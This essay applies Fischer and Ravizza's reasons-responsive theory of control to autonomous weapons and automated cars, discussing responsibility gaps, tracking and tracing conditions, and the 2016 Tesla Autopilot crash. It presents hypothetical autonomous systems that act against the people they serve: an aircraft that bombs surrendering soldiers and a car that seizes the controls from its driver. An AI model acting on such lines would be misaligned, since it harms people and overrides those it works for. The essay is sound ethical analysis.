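# Reasons-responsive control: from single persons to systems of people and machines

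## How a single person controls an action, and why the idea was extended to machines

Reasons-responsive control is an idea from the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility. On this view, a person controls an action, in the sense that makes praise or blame fair, when the action comes from a process that can recognize reasons for and against acting and adjust to them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the idea its best-known form in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, which was mainly about individual people making their own decisions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended it to weapons, cars and other machines that choose their own course once someone has switched them on.

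When a single person acts, we hardly need to ask what has to respond to reasons for that person to be in control. A driver who turns the wheel both responds to reasons and answers for the turn. When an officer launches a drone that selects its own targets, these two roles may be separated. It is then not obvious whether the officer, the drone, or the whole arrangement of people, equipment and rules around them has to respond to reasons for the officer to be in control. To see why, it helps to know what Fischer and Ravizza thought control required and what they left out.

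### Control without alternatives

Causal determinism is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature make everything that happens inevitable. If it is true, it seems that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, and incompatibilists infer that nobody then acts freely. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true. The classical version of their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces to Hobbes and Hume, equates freedom with doing what one wants without obstacles. Its defenders also held that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to.

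This account fails for people who are unable to want certain things. The encyclopedia's example is Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't have wanted to, so it was never really available to her.

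Fischer argues that responsibility never required the ability to do otherwise, so he does not defend that ability. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) begins with two cars. The first works properly. Its driver wants to go right, signals and turns the wheel, and the car goes right. He could have gone left instead. Fischer calls the driver's actual steering "guidance control" and his power to steer the car somewhere else "regulative control". The second car has a hidden steering fault that would make it veer right, exactly as it does now, if the driver tried to go any other way. He never tries to, because he has his own reasons for turning right. The steering works normally, and the fault plays no part in what happens.

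The second driver has lost regulative control, since the car would have gone right whatever he did. But he still guides it just as the first driver does, unlike someone whose car swerves because he sneezed or had a seizure. If he hits a cyclist he saw clearly, the fault in the car is a poor excuse, because he didn't know about it.

The second driver could still have decided to go left, and could have tried. So could the man in John Locke's example, who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked, have decided to leave and tried the door. These remaining options might be what makes both men responsible. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt found a way to remove them. In one such case, a treasurer is wondering whether to steal from a charity. Unknown to her, a neurosurgeon has put a device in her brain that will make her decide to steal at the first sign of an inclination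 towards honesty. She shows no such sign, decides that she wants the money, and takes it, so the device never activates. Most people would blame her, although she could not have chosen otherwise.

The agent had almost no way to do otherwise, but she might at least have shown the inclination that would have set off the device. Fischer calls such possibilities flickers of freedom and thinks they are too slight to matter, because an event that is arbitrary or accidental from the agent's own point of view can't give her control that she would otherwise lack. A critic might answer that a first inclination to be honest is not accidental in the way a twitch is, and philosophers have long disputed such cases. Fischer also points to P. F. Strawson's work on resentment and gratitude, from which some philosophers have concluded that ordinary practices of praise and blame don't presuppose an ability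 to do otherwise.

Even if Frankfurt's cases succeed, determinism might still threaten responsibility in some other way, for instance by placing the ultimate source of an action outside the agent. Fischer concedes this, but he considers the other possible threats and finds none of them convincing. He concludes that determinism is compatible with responsibility, whether or not it takes away alternatives, and calls this position semicompatibilism. He values it partly for its resilience, since he thinks people's standing as responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100% or 99%.

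This case matters for machines because it changes where one looks for control. The treasurer is to blame because her decision came about through ordinary deliberation, and the device never intervened. So Fischer examines what he calls the actual sequence leading to the action. He calls the way a decision comes about a "mechanism", by which he does not mean a physical part. Alternative scenarios still have a more limited use, as evidence about the mechanism. Suppose the same mechanism had operated without the device present, and the treasurer had learned that auditors were coming in the morning. If she would then have left the money alone, that tells us something about her actual deliberation, much as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it. But it doesn't show that she had a second option on the day.

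### The two parts of guidance control

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use Fischer and Ravizza's definition, under which a person has guidance control over an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and is moderately reasons-responsive.

Responding to reasons takes two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise that some fact counts for or against doing something. Reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. They ask whether the buyer would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket. Reactivity concerns whether the buyer would then have decided not to buy it. Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity, and they require that some of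 the reasons a person can recognise be moral ones.

A phobia can impair the second capacity while leaving the first intact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees a person in the street whom he could rescue at no serious risk. He knows that he ought to help, but his fear makes it extremely hard to go out, and he stays indoors. Suppose a neighbour sees the same thing and stays in to finish a film. Both stay in because of something in their own minds, but the neighbour's deliberation could have moved him to help if he had let the reason count, whereas the agoraphobic has already recognised the reason and still doesn't act on it. A mental cause is therefore not enough to make someone responsible for an action.

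Ownership is a separate requirement, because a process can respond very well to reasons and still be someone else's doing. Suppose that scientists secretly stimulate a man's brain so that he reasons his way to a killing. He would still hold his fire if a child walked past, and would call off the killing if he learned that he had the wrong man. Fischer holds that the man lacks guidance control, despite responding to reasons, because the practical reasoning is not his own. He cites the film *The Manchurian Candidate* for such cases. Fischer and Ravizza explain ownership by the agent's taking responsibility for the mechanism, which depends largely on how the agent sees himself. Fischer admits that many philosophers dislike this part of the theory, and says that he could adjust it if he had to.

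Neither requirement obviously limits the mechanism to what happens inside a person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin. She knows the result is random and has chosen to rely on it, so she must expect others to hold her accountable for the outcome. A coin does one simple thing that everyone understands, but the case is harder when someone relies on a device whose behaviour even its makers can't foresee.

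### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one is. The term dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would produce more and more such cases. He observed that with ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual lists what the device will do, so the operator can decide how to use it and is responsible for the result. If the device does something that isn't on the list, the manufacturer is responsible.

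Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how difficult the terrain was, and uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole, though no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on information it collected after landing. A more everyday example is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which costs a lot of money. More testing wouldn't have removed the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error in service has to make errors there. Its makers may be able to prove that it will do well in the long run, but not that it will do well on a particular day.

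Matthias says that Fischer and Ravizza inspired his notion of control, but it matches theirs only loosely. He requires that a responsible agent be able to choose from a suitable set of available alternatives, which sounds like the regulative control that Fischer thinks unnecessary. His main argument survives without this requirement because it is based on prediction. He argues that people can't answer for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. His step from "nobody controlled this outcome" to "nobody is responsible" is weaker. In a footnote he allows that the lift company might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different matter, though it may be the most important one to a victim.

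In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be guilty if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft in his example isn't malfunctioning. It acts for a reason, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose badly, and a system that learns from experience becomes independent of its makers, as grown children do of their parents. The commanding officer could be blamed for taking the risk of sending it, as officers take a risk when they fire artillery that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice. The machine itself is the remaining candidate, but Sparrow thinks that a thing that can't suffer can't be punished.

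He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but have too little moral understanding to be blamed themselves. Since he also holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concludes that it would be wrong to deploy these weapons at all. Matthias, by contrast, thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its practices and laws to deal with the gap.

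The strength of Sparrow's argument depends on how independent he takes the machine to be, and he accepts that the weapons of his own time were close enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. He also assumes that an officer loses control once their orders no longer determine what the machine does. Fischer's account of a single person gives reason to question this, because it doesn't make control depend on any special power to escape outside causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this account, arguing that if control depends on how a decision process responds to reasons, handing part of that process to a machine need not destroy control.

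### Why a person in the loop is too little

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigners rather than philosophers. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, which described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step" beyond a strike that a person authorises, and judged that this could be entirely legal. Ministers meanwhile told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, pointed out that this promise excluded very little, since humans would set at least part of the mission for any weapon anyone imagines. The paper therefore called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the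 target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects; a human operator would have to start the attack by a positive act; and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

The demand for meaningful human control spread quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase and report that it became a major theme at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. They found that the chief motive for the demand was fear of an "accountability gap", and warned that without a definition the phrase might become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Article 36 (2016) answered such complaints by saying that "meaningful" marked a threshold governments still had to work out. Its two starting points were that a machine applying force without any human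 control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any substantive sense.

People in this debate often speak of keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that some person has a place in the chain of events that ends in an attack. The example of the button suggests how little this may amount to, but there are harder cases. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and only sensor and processor reports to rely on. They say that this pilot has meaningful control. Sparrow describes a similar pilot whose display comes from an artificial intelligence that labels each object as friend or foe, and doubts whether the pilot would be responsible if the labels were wrong. Both pilots make the last decision,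 but whether either of them controls the attack seems to depend on how good the rest of the system is and how well the pilot understands it. Sparrow adds that pilots may not keep the last decision for long, because air combat is getting too fast for them and an enemy can easily attack the radio link to a human supervisor.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue more generally that a person in the loop may influence some parts of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. She may lack the information or the options to do anything useful. Even if her deliberate acts make a real difference, she may still lack adequate control because she can't respond properly under pressure or doesn't accurately understand what the machine can do. They compare a system that fails to respond to the relevant human reasons to a person acting under the influence of a phobia or a potent drug. The behaviour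 has a cause in a human mind but lacks the kind of rational control that would justify blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose looking beyond the single operator to the sociotechnical system, which means people, devices, surroundings, rules and institutions considered as one working whole. For a drone, this includes the officer and the aircraft, but also the designers, the officer's training and the procedures for choosing targets. Article 36 had already described human control as part of a wider system in which a particular technology operates in a particular setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added a theory of what that wider system has to do, based on Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements.

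There are four main competing views of what the result means. On the first, the system is part of the decision mechanism through which a person acts, so the person has control when that enlarged mechanism responds to human reasons and someone suitably connected with it understands it. On the second, responsiveness to human reasons is a standard for designing systems well, and meeting it doesn't settle who deserves blame. On the third, only persons respond to reasons, and a system can give them a fair chance to do so or take that chance away. On the fourth, some organised systems are themselves agents with their own reasons.

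## First view: the system is part of the person's decision mechanism

On the first view, an officer who launches a drone acts through it much as she acts through her own deliberation. She resembles someone who settles a question by tossing a coin, although a drone, unlike a coin, has cameras and was designed by a manufacturer. The view stays close to Fischer and Ravizza's theory because it treats control as something a person has over an action. It is also the most literal reading of the 2018 argument for extending their theory to machines.

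### The argument and its weakest premise

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't number their steps, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, only if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.
2. Such a mechanism can extend beyond the person's brain.
3. An autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts.
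4. Therefore a person controls what an autonomous system does only if the enlarged mechanism, with the system in it, meets suitable versions of both requirements.

They borrow premise 1 from Fischer and Ravizza and take no side on whether it belongs to the right theory of responsibility in general. This is a reasonable way to begin a design project, but if Fischer and Ravizza are wrong about single people, the argument gives no reason to think that a system built to meet the new conditions leaves anyone responsible.

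For premise 2 they cite a well-known 1998 argument from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers consider people playing Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 on the screen, including the time needed to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, nobody would hesitate to call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the rotation on the screen is also part of the player's thinking, since the only difference is that it happens outside the skull.

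They also argue that even beliefs can lie partly outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in the notebook he always carries. The philosopher Gertler describes this claim about beliefs as the more contentious part of their case, but premise 2 does not depend on it. When someone works out on paper whether she can afford a house, the process by which she reaches her decision takes place partly on the paper, and Fischer's mechanisms are just processes by which people reach decisions.

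Premise 3 is the most important premise and has the least support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if we consider autonomous systems part of the mechanisms through which people act, then Fischer and Ravizza's conditions may provide the basis for an account of control over them. But they offer little separate argument that we should consider them so. Clark and Chalmers provide only limited support, because their examples all involve a person and a thing that act on each other in the present. They contrast such things with those "dangling at the other end of a long causal chain", and they require the outside resource to be reliably available when the person needs it. A pilot's targeting display might meet these conditions. But a drone that has flown out of radio contact is no longer interacting with the officer when it chooses a target, and the question is whether she controls that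 choice. A legislator who voted for a traffic code ten years ago is even further removed from the system's choices.

Critics of the extended mind also object to an earlier step in the argument. *Extended Control Systems* (Gentry 2020) discusses an objection from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who think it is a fallacy to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact. A commuter may rely on the radio traffic report every morning without the newsreader becoming part of the commuter's mind. Showing that something is part of a mind requires a theory of what makes a process mental, and Adams and Aizawa say that defenders of the extended mind don't have one.

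Gentry answers by claiming less about the mind and more about control. In his example, Caroline has an hour of empty highway ahead and knows that the police patrol it, so she switches on the cruise control, which then does what her foot would have done. Gentry suggests that control extends to an artefact when the artefact processes information about the thing it controls and can keep controlling it unaided, when the person expects certain results from it, and when the person has handed that part of the task over to it. The cruise control case suits the drone better than the Tetris case does, because it doesn't require a continuing exchange between the person and the device.

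This view still falls short of what premise 3 needs. Gentry leaves open whether control in his sense has any bearing on moral responsibility, which is why control matters to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. His conditions also pick out the person who delegates the task, so they apply to Caroline, who hands her speed over to the cruise control, and not to the engineer who tuned it years earlier.

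Probably the best reason to accept premise 3 is simpler. When someone knowingly acts through a machine, the machine's processing is part of how the action came about, and "the machine chose" should be no better an excuse than "the coin chose". This seems right for an officer and her drone, but the principle needs some limit, because many things are part of how any action comes about, including other people's decisions.

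### The old conditions and the new ones

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the requirement that the mechanism respond to reasons and call their version the tracking condition. A system under meaningful human control must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effect. They explain "respond" using conditionals from Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Roughly, the system would behave differently if the facts or the reasons were different.

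The system has to respond to both the facts and the person's reasons. If a commander will not attack a building with children inside, her system has to detect whether children are there and, if they are, hold fire for that reason. If the people inside turn out to be young men carrying explosives, her reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change too. A weapon that detected children perfectly but fired anyway would fail the condition, as would one that was set not to fire on children but couldn't tell them from adults.

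Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Side by side, the two pairs of conditions look like this:

| | One person's guidance control | Meaningful human control of a system |
|---|---|---|
| What must respond to reasons | The mechanism behind the action, such as ordinary deliberation | The whole system of people, devices and surroundings |
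| Whose reasons count | Reasons that the agent's own mechanism can recognise, some of them moral | The relevant moral reasons of users, designers, lawmakers or others |
| Who must understand | The agent, who takes responsibility for the mechanism | At least one person in the system's design or use, not necessarily the operator |
| What the conditions amount to | Together, a full definition of guidance control | Two necessary conditions |

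Premise 3 enlarges the mechanism of one person. The new conditions in the right-hand column also allow the reasons to come from one person and the understanding from another. For example, a military lawyer might write the rule that protects children, an engineer might understand how the drone applies it, and an officer who knows little about either might give the order to launch. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person who acts through the mechanism also owns it. Premises 1 to 3 don't show that the actor and the owner can be different people. To show that, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need a further claim, either that one mechanism can belong to several people or that it is enough for someone suitably placed to answer for it.

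The kind of reason has changed too. For a single person, a child in the line of fire is itself a reason, and the question is whether the person's deliberation can recognise it. The tracking condition instead requires the system to follow the reasons of human beings, and the definition doesn't further restrict whose reasons count. An advantage is that the machine doesn't have to understand any reasons, because the people in the system can supply the understanding or designers can build its results into the machine.

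### Control at a distance

If the system is part of the mechanism, a person can control an attack without doing anything at the moment it happens. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro disagree, holding that a human operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it takes place. Mark Roorda replies that it can be enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. Commanders who follow the procedure will use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they release it anywhere else, their own culpable decision explains the result.

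Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, and that recognised rules and duties can help put someone in control. They disagree with him about whether existing procedures are good enough. Before sending such a weapon, a general would have to judge, among other things, how robust its software is, whether the enemy could take it over and how quickly her staff could switch it off. A procedure can require her to make these judgements without giving her the ability to make them. They also thought that the robots of 2018 would be outside meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, because the robots couldn't make the distinctions that the laws of war require.

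More recently, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2025) has defended weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. He argues that people can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control by setting limits on the operation and the permitted targets in advance. How well this works must depend on how well they can predict what the weapon will encounter. A commander settles most of what a weapon can do by confining it to an empty stretch of sea for one hour, but much less by sending it into a town with the same list of permitted targets.

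Limits of this kind change the weapon's surroundings rather than the weapon, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about traffic. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, engineers could try to improve the car, but a city could also give automated vehicles their own lane, so that they never meet a cyclist. If the road is part of the process that produces the journey, the separate lane can increase a person's control, just as a gambler can increase his control by leaving his bank card at home. This would be strange on a view that looked only at the driver and the car. The car is no more responsive than before, and it would still run over a cyclist who strayed into its lane, but the lane makes it less likely that the car will face a reason to which it can't respond.

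### From braking now to arriving safely

As the system widens, it might have to follow more people's reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) accept that several people can control one system at once, and that a company or a state can control one too. They try to put the various reasons in order, using cars with both manual and automatic modes as an example.

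Mecacci and Santoni de Sio begin with the traffic psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the car from moment to moment. They think a car can respond to someone on one of these levels without being under that person's control. Otherwise, a passenger who typed in an address would be in control even if she had no idea how the car would get there. Software could also count as a controller, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

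Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then borrow from philosophers who study how people explain actions. A driver who turns right may mean to steer right, but also to leave the highway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these intentions explains the turn. They arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. The intention to brake now is at the proximal end. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and laws and social norms are further out. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and usually work through more proximal ones, as a plan to go home works through a series of turns. Drivers are typically near the proximal end of the scale and governments near the distal end.

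Whether a reason is proximal depends only on its place in the order of reasons. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars around a crater has a proximal reason, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive. Not everyone needs a reason at every point in the order. A bus passenger, for example, plans to reach a certain stop by a certain time but forms no intentions about the steering.

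Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule to show how engineers could use the scale. The car disregards any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and responds to the most proximal of the reasons that remain. In one of their two stories, Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives home by hand through thick fog. The car leaves her in control until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because driving straight on would have conflicted with her plan to get home safely. In the other, John passes the same wreck with his autopilot on and doesn't feel like stopping, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to get home.

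Lucy's story fits the first view well, because the car does what she would have done if she had seen the wreck. John's story is harder to fit, because his car overrides both his intention and his plan for lawmakers' reasons. There may be human control in his story, but John has very little of it. On Fischer's account of a single person's control, John doesn't guide the car to the roadside, just as the treasurer would not have guided her own decision if the neurosurgeon's device had activated.

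The rule also assumes that more distal reasons are more important. Imagine a driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid a child. Her reason for turning the wheel is highly proximal and the traffic rule about white lines is distal, so a car that applied the scheme literally would stay in its lane. One could answer that protecting life is more distal still, and that the traffic rule exists for its sake, but that ranking would rest on a prior judgement about which matters more. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would probably agree. They say that a different rule could give more weight to the freedom of individual drivers, and that they aren't necessarily advocating cars like John's.

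### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a truck turning left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. He had been using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that keep the car in its lane and at a chosen speed while the driver supervises. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip largely from data the car had stored.

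Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last action was to set the speed to 74 miles per hour, just under two minutes before the crash. The road was straight, and each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other vehicle and react. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked. Autopilot did not detect the truck, and Tesla had not designed it to recognise traffic crossing the car's path.

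Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. It did not respond to his more distal reason, which was to reach his destination alive. An ordinary brake pedal does not respond to a plan either, but in an old car the driver himself turns the plan into braking and steering, and he knows that nothing else will. This driver had handed those tasks to a machine that could do them only some of the time. When it failed to detect the truck, no part of the system was left to turn his wish to survive into braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, meaning that people had less control over the system than they ought to have had.

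They add that the car couldn't tell that its driver was unable to step in, and so had no fallback, such as slowing down and stopping, once he ignored its requests. The NTSB findings show that Autopilot did have such a fallback. If the driver ignored a series of visual warnings and chimes, the car would stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. But touching the wheel restarted the series. On this trip, the car displayed its first warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. The system used pressure on the wheel as a stand-in for attention, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without looking at the road. The findings make the diagnosis more precise without overturning it. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention and had built a response, but it depended on pressure on the wheel rather than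 on whether the driver was watching the road.

The car did not respond to other people's reasons either. The speed limit was 65 miles per hour, but on that road the car would have accepted a setting of up to 90. A car that followed Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example rule would have refused to go above 65. According to the owner's manual, the automatic steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic. The road at Williston was not one of these, but the car still let the driver switch Autopilot on. Tesla had a good reason to keep Autopilot off such roads and had written it down, but had not built it into the car. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions for which they designed them. This would serve the same purpose as the separate lane, but through software that identifies which road the car is on. After a very similar crash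 at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB again listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot in this way as a contributing factor.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but its account of the probable cause starts with the truck driver, who should have given way and didn't. This is awkward for the first view. If the system is the whole traffic system, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, then the truck driver is part of it, and his failure to give way is one way it failed to respond to good reasons. But it would be very odd to call him part of the Tesla driver's decision mechanism. The broad notion of a system is useful for finding everything that went wrong at Williston, but working out what the Tesla driver controlled seems to require a narrower one.

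### What the two conditions leave open

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, and don't claim that they are jointly sufficient. So the conditions can show that people lack meaningful control over a system, but not that they have it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't always keep to this limit. They describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because doing so will give her an advantage. They argue that the attack meets both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has, and conclude that she is clearly culpable. That verdict is surely correct, but it follows from the two conditions alone only if they are sufficient.

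The same case shows that a system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. This is the right result if control is what makes people responsible, because a murderer who plans a killing with a clear head also has guidance control. Luciano Siebert, van den Hoven and colleagues later repeated the warning for artificial intelligence in general in TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*. They wrote that a system can be under the control of some people and still produce results that society at large finds unacceptable.

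Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) say that which reasons count as relevant, and whose, depends on the setting and on moral judgement. They would have a self-driving car obey all the traffic laws and some of the unwritten customs of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar idea of those customs. A robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. So two people could agree about every fact of the Williston crash and still disagree about whether the car was under meaningful human control, because one thinks a car should enforce the speed limit and the other thinks the driver should decide. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and that people who share the ideal still disagree about how to put it into practice.

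When a car takes instructions from its driver, its maker and the state, someone has to decide whose reasons take priority if they conflict. This problem hardly comes up for a single person, because it is clear whose deliberation has to respond to reasons. Treating the car as part of the driver's decision mechanism might suggest that the driver's reasons should take priority, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own example rule gives priority to the law.

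## Second view: tracking reasons is a standard for design, not a ground for blame

Perhaps John's car should stop at a wreck even when John doesn't feel like it, but that is a claim about what makes a good car, and it hardly shows that John was in control. On the second view, the whole tracking condition is a standard for how a system of people and machines ought to behave, and it doesn't determine who is to blame for a crash.

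### From excusing people to improving systems

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is for judging what people have already done, and it may excuse someone like the agoraphobic who stayed indoors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven favour value-sensitive design, which aims to have moral values shape a technology while engineers can still change it, so they wrote their two conditions as requirements for designers. In their view, tracing is a way to make sure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as a way to find culprits.

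On this view, a failure therefore calls for redesign rather than blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off on the road. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the problem, she is blameless. The manufacturer still has to find out what is wrong with the wheel, and the fault is a reason to redesign the car.

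If designers ignore this standard, drivers may take the blame for the designers' choices. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, a 2023 interview, researchers observe that makers of partly automated cars hold the driver responsible at all times, although drivers often can't realistically step in soon enough. The driver then absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. The researchers want designs that make developers and users more likely to have enough knowledge and time to carry their responsibility.

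The change of purpose also affects how much responsiveness is enough. Fischer and Ravizza need a threshold because they want to say whether a person has guidance control. A designer more often wants to know which of two versions is better. This is why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call tracking and tracing "criteria" where the 2018 paper had called them "conditions", a shift they describe as "subtle but substantial". People don't have meaningful control over a system that fails a necessary condition, but if it only does badly on a criterion, they have less control than they could, and the designers know where to start work.

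In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes a method he and his colleagues developed for scoring how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exert over it. Such a score could show that one dashboard is better than another. It couldn't settle whether a driver with a middling score was to blame for a crash, because that would require a cut-off that could be defended on moral grounds.

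Designers may also have to trade one kind of control against another. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* compares three ways of getting automated cars to share the road with human drivers. Cars that imitate human drivers may fit in better, but they may also create new hazards and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Cars that strictly follow the law are better for accountability, but they leave some of the dangers of mixed traffic and may restrict people's freedom. Leaving the hard decisions to the driver brings back the danger of a sudden handover. The paper treats this as a case of "moral overload", in which nobody can meet all the obligations at once, and suggests that new technology could gradually reduce the conflict. Gradual improvement is a reasonable aim for a design programme, but a court has to treat the defendant fairly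 in the case before it.

It is less clear whether anyone still deserves blame if tracking reasons is a standard for design. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* distinguishes merit-based blame, which is appropriate only if the person deserves it, from consequence-based blame, which is appropriate only if it is likely to improve the person's behavior. Fischer and Ravizza were looking for the control that makes blame fair, whereas a design standard is meant to produce good results in the future, so one might expect desert to no longer matter.

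I think a design choice made only for safety can also change how much blame people deserve. For example, a town puts up a speed-limit sign to make the road safer. Once the sign is up, a driver who ignores it deserves a fine, which she wouldn't have deserved if the limit had been secret. Likewise, engineers could give drivers clearer warnings solely to prevent crashes, and drivers who ignored those warnings would deserve more of the blame.

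What people deserve does become irrelevant if designers care only about results. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deny that a driverless train was under meaningful human control if nobody, including its makers, properly understood it, even if it almost never hurt anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also keep a place for deserved blame, but as one concern among several. They also worry that people may be unable to account for what a system did, and that designers and users may not recognise their obligations.

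### Which reasons a system should track

A standard for designers has to specify which kind of reason the system should respond to, because "reason" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating a motivating reason as a mental state consisting of a belief and a desire. His example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

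Most people who work on meaningful human control write about motivation. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want cars to respond to intentions and plans. In an earlier paper on convoys of automated trucks, Calvert, Mecacci and others count anything that can motivate and explain what people do as a reason. Steven Umbrello, writing about smart homes, wants a heating system to vary with its owner's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp objects that people often reason badly, so a system that follows someone's reasoning will also follow her mistakes. He thinks it should vary with her reasons instead. His correction doesn't seem to have caught on, since Calvert still describes tracking in terms of human reasons and intentions.

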